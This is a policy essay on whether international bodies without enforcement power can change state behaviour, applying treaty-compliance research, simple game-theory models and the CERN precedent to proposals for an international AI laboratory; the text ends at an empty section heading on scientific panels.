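# Can International Bodies Without Enforcement Power Do More Than Issue Opinions?

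## What enforcement is, and how a body can change behaviour without it

International organisations can seldom punish a government that ignores them. They publish assessments, host negotiations, write standards and sometimes send inspectors, and governments and companies decide how to respond. This has become a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and neither government has accepted an outside body that could penalise it over them. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global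 Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can overrule a state. Chatham House counts this lack of enforcement power among the main barriers to cooperation. Yet bodies with no power to punish have operated in other fields for decades, and some seem to have changed what states do. Whether AI bodies could do the same depends on how the older ones managed it, and on who, if anyone, imposed consequences for ignoring them.

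### Four powers that people often confuse

An international body can have the power to advise, to set rules, to verify that parties keep the rules, or to punish parties that break them. It can have any one of these powers without the others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, only advises. The literature review *International AI Institutions* quotes its mantra, which is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The International Civil Aviation Organization can set rules by voting to adopt operating and safety regulations for international flights. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains that under treaties of this type the vote binds all parties, though they often have a right to opt out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify that states do not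 divert nuclear material to weapons.

Enforcement power, in the strict sense, is a body's own legal authority to impose a penalty on a state or company that breaks a rule. Few international bodies have this power, and even the World Trade Organization (WTO) has little of it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the set of trade rules that preceded the WTO, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that members used sanctions only once in GATT's history. The WTO's founders reversed the veto, so that rulings and permission to retaliate went through unless every member objected. But the WTO still collects no fines and only permits the injured country to retaliate.

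Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate question from whether it can be enforced. Most treaties create legal obligations without a court that can compel a state to appear before it. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen note in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that "soft law", meaning codes, principles and standards without legal force, can still be enforced by non-legal means. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that ignores a standard, and a journal can refuse to publish research done outside accepted ethical principles.

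Writers on AI do not always distinguish verification from enforcement. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus and norm-setting, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Verification is not a separate model. Checking compliance without punishing violations has long been an option, but a reader of this list could conclude that a body must either talk or enforce.

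### When a body has done more than give an opinion

A body has done more than issue an opinion if some government or company behaved differently because of it. Compliance, the usual measure, is a poor guide to this. Chayes and Chayes report that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas their commission set, and the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The Americans were building none at the time, and the agreement allowed the Soviets to finish those under construction, so both countries could comply by continuing what they were already doing.

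A treaty can also change a state's behaviour even when the state fails to comply. Suppose a state promises to cut a pollutant by 30 percent, would have cut it by 5 percent without the treaty, and actually cuts it by 20 percent. The state is in breach, but the treaty has led it to cut 15 percentage points more than it otherwise would have.

Downs and colleagues focus on the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, the situation at signing or a projection of the trend before it. Both are crude, as they admit, but still better than counting violations.

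Some texts have fairly clearly failed to change behaviour. After the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, researchers asked officials and other informed people in four high-income countries what had changed. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel*. The answers were much the same eleven months and four years after adoption.

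### Eight routes from a finding to a change in conduct

The simplest way a body can change behaviour without enforcement is by sharing information. It gathers evidence that single governments lack or distrust, the evidence changes what a government thinks is in its own interest, and the government acts accordingly. Having rivals read the same report helps, because each can then expect the others to be worried too. Formal negotiations on climate change opened in February 1991, after two years of preparatory work by the IPCC. Evidence about AI is harder to obtain. *International AI Institutions* reports the objection that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers studying digital technologies often cannot access the companies' data.

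Common standards, such as the procedures pilots and air traffic controllers use, work differently because their users gain from following the same ones, more or less whatever they are. Once most countries have adopted a standard, a country that departs from it mainly hurts itself, so the body's job is to get countries to agree on one. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and even sceptics of unenforced treaties accept that it needs little enforcement.

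Early detection matters when someone gains by cheating. If inspectors or monitors are likely to notice a breach soon, the cheater has a shorter head start and others have time to respond. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters violations "regardless of the prospect of sanctions" because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. Downs and colleagues reply with a question that the strategist Fred Iklé used as a title, "After Detection—What?", and argue that nearly all of transparency's effect comes from the reaction that follows it.

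A body can also change a government's conduct by providing technical help when the government is willing to comply but unable to. A state may promise to cut sulphur dioxide, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the state must pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire people who understand them and check the results. When the Soviet Union broke up, several of the new states inherited duties to destroy nuclear weapons but lacked the knowledge and money to do it. Lending engineers to such a state may achieve far more than threatening it.

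A body can also use conditional access, in which it or its members reserve a benefit for those who meet agreed conditions. The International Monetary Fund lends on conditions about the borrower's economic performance, a practice it established by interpreting its own founding agreement. Simsek and a co-author at the University of Hamburg argue that scholars of compliance have concentrated on penalties and neglected rewards of this kind. Rewards and penalties are hard to separate. A country that has come to depend on a benefit will experience its withdrawal as a punishment, and if the benefit is withdrawn because the country broke a rule, the withdrawal is a sanction. Conditional access differs mostly in its starting point, since a state must first want what the body or its members can offer.

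Diplomats mention reputation more than any other route, but the evidence for it is mixed. Chayes and Chayes cite the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have prompted some American counter-move, but building one in breach of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship for years. Reputation also affects individuals. In the first decade of the GATT, many delegates had drafted the rules themselves and were embarrassed when their own governments broke them. But governments can sometimes gain a good name with little effort. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that some ratify human rights treaties they have no intention of keeping, to gain admission to an organisation or to escape criticism.

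When a country adopts an international rule into its own law, its courts and regulators can enforce the rule even though the international body cannot. In the United States and many other countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law. Even where it does not, civil servants treat it as the rule to follow, and an official who proposes to break it has to justify doing so. When the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit's rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, so it may not have constrained the tests much. A treaty can also help a government defend its policies. Uruguay relied on the WHO's tobacco convention to defend one of its measures before a tribunal, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants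 of health* describes the convention as of paramount importance in that defence.

The last route is third-party enforcement, in which states, banks, ports or buyers impose penalties that the body cannot. Oil tankers are the clearest case. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule. The MARPOL convention required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in harbour, and port authorities could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator some $20,000, well above the usual fines. Compliance became almost perfect without the international maritime body punishing anyone, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. Something similar happens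 in finance, where banks shun countries on a money-laundering blacklist. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced* (Menashe, 2026) reports that people now also expect trade deals, certification schemes, courts and supply-chain rules to enforce labour law.

### The dispute over compliance

In the 1990s, scholars argued at length about how much these routes can achieve without punishment. Chayes and Chayes, both lawyers, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this, since there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for finding the assumption plausible: governments follow rules by default because constantly recalculating their interests takes time and effort; they helped to write the treaty and would not have signed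 one that ignored their interests; and officials feel bound by law much as other people do.

On this account, breaches usually have innocent or half-innocent causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. The GATT prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily", and it is hard to say whether that broke the rule. States may also lack the capacity to comply, as in the sulphur case. And large social changes take time, so many countries will be behind schedule at any given moment. Deliberate defiance seems rare. The political scientist Robert Keohane went through two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. The remedies that follow from this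 account are clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, more openness and more help. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

Downs and colleagues accept most of these observations but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring district that has cut none. The totals are about equal, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and if they avoid commitments that would need policing, compliance will look excellent and enforcement will look unnecessary, even if harder agreements would need it.

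They support this with several cases. The plan to protect the Mediterranean from pollution won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution rose. The rules of eleven fisheries commissions were weakly enforced, and rich countries often ignored them even though they could have monitored their own fleets. The naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington after the First World War was unusually ambitious, and its members deliberately broke it. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced, which ambiguity in the treaty's text cannot explain. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties as their commitments grew steadily more demanding.

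The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Chayes and Chayes themselves wrote that parties who doubt each other's compliance may settle for a looser agreement, which is an early version of the selection argument, though they regard such an agreement as a possible start to something more serious. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement clauses (about 30 percent of strategic delivery vehicles and 40 percent of warheads in one case), but they suspect that political change in Moscow was the main cause. They also grant that technology, prices and new ideas have produced more compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their positive case rests on selected counterexamples, and they say that any attempt to list the treaties states might have signed would be hopelessly circular.

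Their article suggests in an aside that the most effective enforcement is probably decentralised, carried out by individual states or through domestic law. If so, a deep agreement still needs someone who can penalise cheating, but the international body itself need not have that power.

### Self-enforcing agreements, with two states and small numbers

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would make that party worse off, even with no outsider to punish it. To see when this is possible, suppose two states each choose between developing a technology with care and racing. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same choice.

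| | The other state is careful | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 in the mild case, 5 in the hard case | 2 |

In the mild case, racing alone yields 3. Each state prefers to be careful if the other is, and fears only being left behind. Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to the other being careful. Care yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above 2/3. A body with no power at all can change the outcome through information alone, because a credible report that the other side is being careful may raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8.

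In the hard case, a state that races alone gets 5. Its expected payoff is 2 + 3*p* from racing and 4*p* from taking care. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, racing is the better choice whatever the state believes. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no report or inspection will solve it in a single round.

One way out is to change the payoffs. In the economist Scott Barrett's formal model, countries are free to leave an agreement, and large numbers of them stay in mainly when cooperation gains them little over acting alone. He accordingly wrote in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, "may not have increased global net benefits substantially". His later work emphasizes treaty design. Barrett and his co-authors (2024) credit the success of the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL to the way both work through markets. Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in chlorofluorocarbons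 with non-members, and ports that apply MARPOL admit only ships that meet its technical standard. Each country that joins therefore increases the losses from staying out. In the example, a trade restriction that reduces a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 turns the hard case into the mild one, where confidence in the other side is enough to sustain cooperation.

The other solution is repetition. Suppose the two states play the hard case every year, each year's payoff counts for 0.8 of the previous year's, and both race permanently once one discovers the other racing. Staying careful is then worth 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 and so on, which adds up to 20. A cheater gets 5 a year until it is discovered and 2 a year after that.

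| Years of racing before the other state responds | Total value of cheating | Total value of care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 20 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Never discovered | 25.0 | 20 |

Care holds only if the cheating is discovered within four rounds. That limit depends on how patient the states are. If next year counts for 0.9 of this year, discovery within ten rounds is soon enough, but if it counts for 0.5, discovery must come after a single round. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that this sort of repeated game has dominated thinking about international institutions since the mid-1980s. In it, the institution supplies information about who is complying, and the states do the punishing.

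Deeper agreements are harder to sustain through retaliation. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent survives if violators face two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the finding that larger cuts are harder to sustain applies more generally.

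This argument assumes that the other state can still respond after it discovers cheating. Suppose racing gives the cheater some chance of a decisive lead, with a payoff of 5 in every later year whatever the rival does. Cheating becomes attractive once that chance exceeds 58 percent if the rival would otherwise respond after one year, or 19 percent if it would respond after four. A larger payoff lowers both thresholds. If the lead is certain and permanent, even fast detection does not deter cheating, because the threatened punishment never comes. The same is true of irreversible harm, which neither side can undo by going back to racing. For AI, the assumption that the rival can still respond is the most doubtful one. Chatham House describes the prize in the US–China competition as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. If governments believe that, they will discount a body that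 only detects cheating, even if the belief is wrong.

Racing permanently also leaves the punisher 2 a year worse off than mutual care would, so after a breach both states have reason to forgive and start again. A potential cheater may count on this, which would weaken the threat.

### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues addressed the question quantitatively in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They screened roughly 24,000 records for quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries and kept 224 studies. About 82 of these reported results in enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team converted the results to a common scale and compared six fields: environment, human rights,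 humanitarian affairs, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties showed consistent progress towards their aims. Treaties in the other five fields had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some were associated with harm. Outside trade and finance, they compared four features that negotiators can include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They define enforcement as a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion, that a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver.

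This finding counts against the hope that openness and oversight are enough on their own, and it fits what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Two other findings fit that prediction less well. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, perhaps because members can withdraw market access from each other without any committee's help. Treaties also showed larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiation itself, with its publicity and personal contacts, may matter more than the resulting law.

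The evidence has serious limits. The 53 treaties are a tiny and unrepresentative share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and a treaty enters the sample only if someone chose to quantify its effects. The Z-statistic, used as the common scale, measures how clearly a result differs from zero, so a small effect in a large dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

Selection is a deeper problem. A treaty looks more effective than it is when states that already intend to behave well are keen to sign, and less effective when repressive governments sign for diplomatic credit. Results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child are unstable. Hoffman's team associates it with increases in child labour and no improvement in health, while an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which handled selection differently, found a weak benefit for measles vaccination.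 Negotiators also choose where to put enforcement clauses, presumably favouring treaties whose outcomes governments already care about. The link between such clauses and better results therefore does not prove that adding one to a weak treaty would make it effective.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as enforcement. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, whereas Poirier's definition covers only consequences from a legal authority. Under that narrower definition, a body whose findings lead banks to cut off a country voluntarily has no enforcement mechanism. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether pressure from banks, buyers or insurers can substitute for a sanction.

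## CERN and the proposals to build an AI laboratory like it

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does not inspect national laboratories or write rules for them, yet governments have paid for it since 1954. People who want states to work together on developing advanced AI, or at least on studying its safety, often take CERN as their model. How well the model would work for AI depends on why governments pay for CERN and what, if anything, they gave up when they joined.

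### How CERN works

After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments for an international physics laboratory, as Chatham House recounts in its assessment of a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), put a Council of member states in charge. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, however much it contributes. Most decisions require a simple majority, the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

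Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years, though the Council can adjust them for special circumstances. For 2026, CERN lists 25 members contributing a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs, and associate members contributing another 44 million. Germany pays 252 million, or 20 percent of the members' total, and Estonia pays about 2 million. Each member has one vote, which favors small countries. The seventeen members that pay least contribute about 23 percent of the members' total, but they have enough votes to pass the budget over the objections of the other eight.

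Under the Convention, CERN also "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. They could not withdraw during the Convention's first seven years, but since then any member that gives notice can leave at the end of the following financial year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

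### Why members pay

The CERN Convention provides for two sanctions, despite CERN's reputation for needing none. A member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its combined contributions for the current and previous years, unless two-thirds of the members accept that it could not help falling behind. Two-thirds of the members can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. CERN therefore has enforcement power in the strict sense, though only over its own members and only by taking away what membership gave them. The Council can also be lenient. It waived the entire 2026 contribution of Ukraine, an associate member, and the full members covered the shortfall (CERN, 2026).

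The cost of the machines is a better explanation than these clauses for why most governments keep paying, since expulsion is no threat to a government that has lost interest in particle physics. Suppose an accelerator costs 100 and ten countries each value it at 30. None would build it alone, because the builder would lose 70. If they share the cost equally, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead.

Such an arrangement risks free-riding, because anyone can read what CERN publishes. A country that leaves saves its contribution of 10 and keeps whatever part of the 30 in benefits comes from published physics. If that part is worth 12, the country stays, because it nets 20 as a member and 12 outside. It does better outside only if that part is worth more than 20.

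CERN depends on benefits that it can withhold. Members vote on which machines to build, and their scientists work on them. Their companies also gain, since CERN's purchasing rules aim for what its *Partnerships* calls "balanced industrial return" for member states. The Convention also deals with countries that might wait to join until others have paid for a machine. A latecomer must contribute to past capital spending, and the money reduces the other members' bills.

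### The break with Russia

Russia lost access to CERN after it invaded Ukraine. It was never a member, but it had observer status and a cooperation agreement that renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice. Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the invasion. In December 2023 it decided to let the agreement lapse, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. CERN's agreement with Belarus had expired that June.

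CERN kept some ties with Russian and Belarusian scientists. They could stay if they belonged to an institution outside those countries, and about 90 people from Russian institutes found posts in Europe or the United States that allowed them to stay (CERN, 2023). Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

CERN also kept working with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, but nearly 80 percent of its budget comes from Russia. A proposal to exclude it fell short of the required two-thirds in the CERN Council in June 2024. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal, while many countries abstained. The agreement with JINR then renewed for another five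 years in January 2025, under the terms that CERN (2022) set out. The two organisations may continue existing projects but not start new ones, and each has barred the other's scientists from its councils and committees (Meduza, 2024).

The Council withdrew a benefit from Russia because of its conduct outside CERN and did not accuse it of breaking CERN's rules. This was therefore a case of conditional access, and the penalty clauses played no part. There is no sign that the withdrawal affected the war, which is unsurprising because particle physics matters little to a government at war. The decision also burdened CERN and its partners, who had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments, plus equipment and other contributions in kind worth 50 million.

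Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works at the German laboratory DESY, told Physics Today that young Russians without access to CERN may look to China or work for the military. An AI laboratory that excluded a country would face a worse problem, because that country could have its researchers build a rival system.

### What members did not give up

Joining CERN does not oblige a state to stop any work of its own. Members may build their own accelerators, and non-members such as the United States and Japan have built large ones. The Convention instead requires CERN to avoid duplicating work already under way in its members' national laboratories, as far as its own aims allow.

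By the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, CERN has changed what governments do, because few European states, if any, would have built machines of this size alone. But they only had to agree to pay for the machines together, and none had to abandon a project it wanted. CERN is good evidence that states will pool money for something they all want but cannot afford individually. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back from a project they all want if several of them could fund it alone.

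### The AI versions

Proposals for a joint AI laboratory differ most in how they treat people who stay outside it. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, described one of the strictest in April 2023. In his thought experiment, "the Island", experts may try to build AI far beyond human ability only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts are illegal, and companies may sell a system only after researchers have proved it safe. Hogarth cites CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation. CERN operates without a profit motive, but no government outlawed private physics to create it, whereas Hogarth's plan relies mainly on the ban.

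Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) later in 2023, based on the same principle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Member states would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere except in the consortium's secure facility, and would share the benefits of what it built. Narrower AI would remain legal. The proposal leaves aside how to win political support for the moratorium and what rules would enforce it, and CERN's example does not help with either.

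At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other companies were willing. He said he thought so, and that he had long hoped for an "international CERN equivalent" in which the best researchers, along with philosophers and social scientists, would take the final steps to AGI together. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) includes the exchange and quotes the journalist Robert Wright's comment that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree.

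Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. His later, more modest plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, leaves out the joint laboratory and proposes an American standards body that would test models before release, at first with the companies' voluntary cooperation.

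Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued in 2025 that Intelsat was an overlooked and better precedent than CERN for a technology with so much commercial value. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, the American participant, started with about 61 percent. The United States could accept this more easily than CERN's rule of one vote each, under which small contributors could have outvoted it. Its allies got a share in a system they could not have built themselves. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik.

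Intelsat also placed a weak restraint on its members. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, a member that planned a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat first about whether it would do the consortium significant economic harm. Intelsat could reply only with a recommendation. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the American national interest, and a private rival, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite four years later. The history supports Forethought's claim that states can own a valuable technology together, at least when the leading state starts with most of the votes. It offers less hope that a shared body can restrain its members, because the arrangement broke down once Intelsat's most powerful member wanted competition.

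European governments mainly want to catch up in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, drew up a blueprint. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* presents the laboratory as a way to build trustworthy AI and to remedy Europe's scattered investment in technology. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the plan was for a public-private non-profit that would welcome partners from outside the EU and hand over successful ventures once private capital was ready to fund them. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the initiative was due to launch in late March.

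On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It is very probably the Franco-German plan under a new name, since it has the same initials and the same main backers.

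Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). That is €160 million a year, roughly what France alone pays to CERN. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, which may include public money, and an expected start for the laboratory in the second quarter of 2027.

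EFAI is one of several European efforts to create more developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge will pay for one project to train such a model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body. Germany's innovation agency has €125 million for up to ten teams in what the OECD describes as a competition to found European frontier laboratories. None of these programmes involves asking anyone to stop developing frontier AI, and if they succeed, more organisations will be competing to build it.

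| Proposal | Who may join | Who holds the models | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's Island | Experts admitted to one secure facility; states unspecified | The facility, until researchers prove a system safe | Illegal, for AI far beyond human ability |
| MAGIC | States that sign the agreement | The consortium | Moratorium on advanced AI; narrow AI allowed |
| Hassabis's final phase | The best researchers worldwide | Unspecified | Depends on worldwide agreement to minimum standards |
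| A consortium on Intelsat's pattern | States that invest, with votes by share | The investors jointly | Members consult first, but may go ahead |
| EFAI | Seven European states, the Commission and private partners at launch | Presumably the laboratory, with successful ventures passing to private investors | Unrestricted |

### How AI differs from particle physics

CERN's members can publish everything because discoveries like the Higgs boson have no market, so no member loses sales when another country reads the results. An AI model can earn money as soon as it is released, so Chatham House expects companies to guard their data, designs and engineering methods. States and companies that put money into a joint laboratory would want a share of the revenue, and CERN's Convention has no rules for dividing revenue. Intelsat had such rules, which is the best argument for preferring it as a model.

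Secrecy is another difficulty. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, while repeating an experiment from a CERN paper still requires an accelerator. CFG therefore wants the European laboratory to take on security-sensitive and dual-use (civilian and military) research and to protect it against espionage. That is probably sensible for frontier AI, but such a laboratory could not keep CERN's duty to publish or its exclusion of military work. Governments would also want an exemption like CERN's for information related to their security, which in AI could cover most of what is worth sharing.

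Even in physics, CERN has found it hard to avoid military matters. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of one of its experiments, notes that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others have sanctioned for acquiring goods for the Russian military. CERN can argue that its own machines have no military purpose. But nobody can separate the civilian and military parts of a general-purpose AI system, because a system that can find and repair software flaws can also find flaws to attack.

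Large physics projects are slow. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade. The CERN Council hopes to decide by 2028 whether to go ahead with its next large accelerator, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Defenders of the analogy reasonably reply that computing centres can grow much faster than an accelerator because they consist of many identical chips. But the politics may take longer than the construction. If EFAI keeps to its timetable, work will start about a year and a half after the first announcement. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, which would increase it more than sixfold in eighteen months.

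The CERN Council raised members' contributions by only 0.39 percent for 2026, according to its *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025). In February 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on servers and data centres. That is more than a hundred times the combined contributions of CERN's members.

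The comparison matters because cost holds CERN together. In the earlier example, no country could gain by building the accelerator alone. Now suppose that a machine costing 100 is worth 200 to one country if nobody else has it, but only 50 if the other nine have it too. Building alone leaves the country 100 ahead, and sharing the cost ten ways leaves it 40 ahead, so it builds alone. The leading AI companies, and governments that regard them as a strategic asset, are much closer to this position than CERN's members are. Most European states are not in this position, which is why pooling makes sense for them. The United States and China have the least reason to join, though their participation would matter most for safety.

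### A laboratory limited to safety research

Some proponents would avoid most of these problems by having the laboratory study safety and leave the building of frontier models to others. Chatham House says it could produce tests of models' robustness, tools for auditing them, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. Companies tend to supply too little of this because competitors would benefit from it without paying. The computer scientist Gary Marcus argues that such an institution could take safety research further than any single company or country can. Holger Hoos, another computer scientist, has called a CERN for AI a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world.

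This version most resembles CERN. The laboratory could publish most of its results, any group of countries could start it, and no one would have to give up anything they already do. Countries that lack computing power would gain from joining, much as small countries gain from CERN. If CFG is right that customers adopt trustworthy systems more readily, companies might use the laboratory's methods without government pressure.

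The main difficulty is access to the models. CERN owns its accelerator, so it decides who may use it. A safety laboratory would probably not own the most capable models and would have to ask the companies for access. Several leading companies have promised access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much such promises mean without regulation behind them. Companies also have reason to refuse, because testing a model properly may require a copy of it, which could leak to competitors or criminals.

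Researchers at a separate institution would also learn of new dangers later than the companies' own staff, and the best researchers might prefer to work where the newest models are. These problems are smaller for research into the inner workings of models, which may not need the latest models.

Proponents reply that a public laboratory would be more independent than the companies' own safety teams. CERN has legal immunities and direct funding from many governments, which make it harder for a single government or company to capture. Similar protections would help an AI laboratory publish unwelcome findings, but they would not oblige a company to open its models to inspection. The laboratory could trade for access if it had something the companies wanted, such as scarce computing power or an approval that customers valued. Otherwise it would depend on national law to gain access.

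### Why replacing private development requires a ban

A laboratory that is supposed to replace private development has a harder task. Moving the work into one place is meant to let researchers go slowly and test thoroughly. But caution gives outsiders time to overtake the laboratory, so the more careful it is, the more a company gains by staying out. In the hard case of the game between two states, a state gets 5 if it races alone and 4 if both are careful. Founding a joint laboratory does not by itself reduce the payoff from racing alone.

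The laboratory could try to outspend everyone, but it would then need a budget closer to Alphabet's than to CERN's, and the pressure to stay ahead would push it to hurry, which it was founded to avoid. It could also buy out its competitors by offering existing companies a share of the proceeds, as Intelsat did with its investors. Those companies might accept, but once they had withdrawn, a newcomer would have the commercial market to itself, so investors would have a strong reason to fund one.

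The remaining option is to ban the work outside the laboratory. Hogarth and the MAGIC proposal both include such a ban, and Hassabis comes close to one when he makes a pause conditional on the whole world agreeing. Someone would have to define the forbidden work, detect it and penalize it, and CERN has no experience of doing any of this.

Member states, rather than the laboratory, could outlaw private development at home and police their own companies, and Hogarth suggested that governments regulate access to the most advanced chips. But a government that doubted whether the others were policing their companies would be as tempted to cheat as before, and countries that never joined would have no obligations. The members would need a way to check on one another, a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and some leverage over nonmembers.

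## The scientific panels on the ozone layer and the climate

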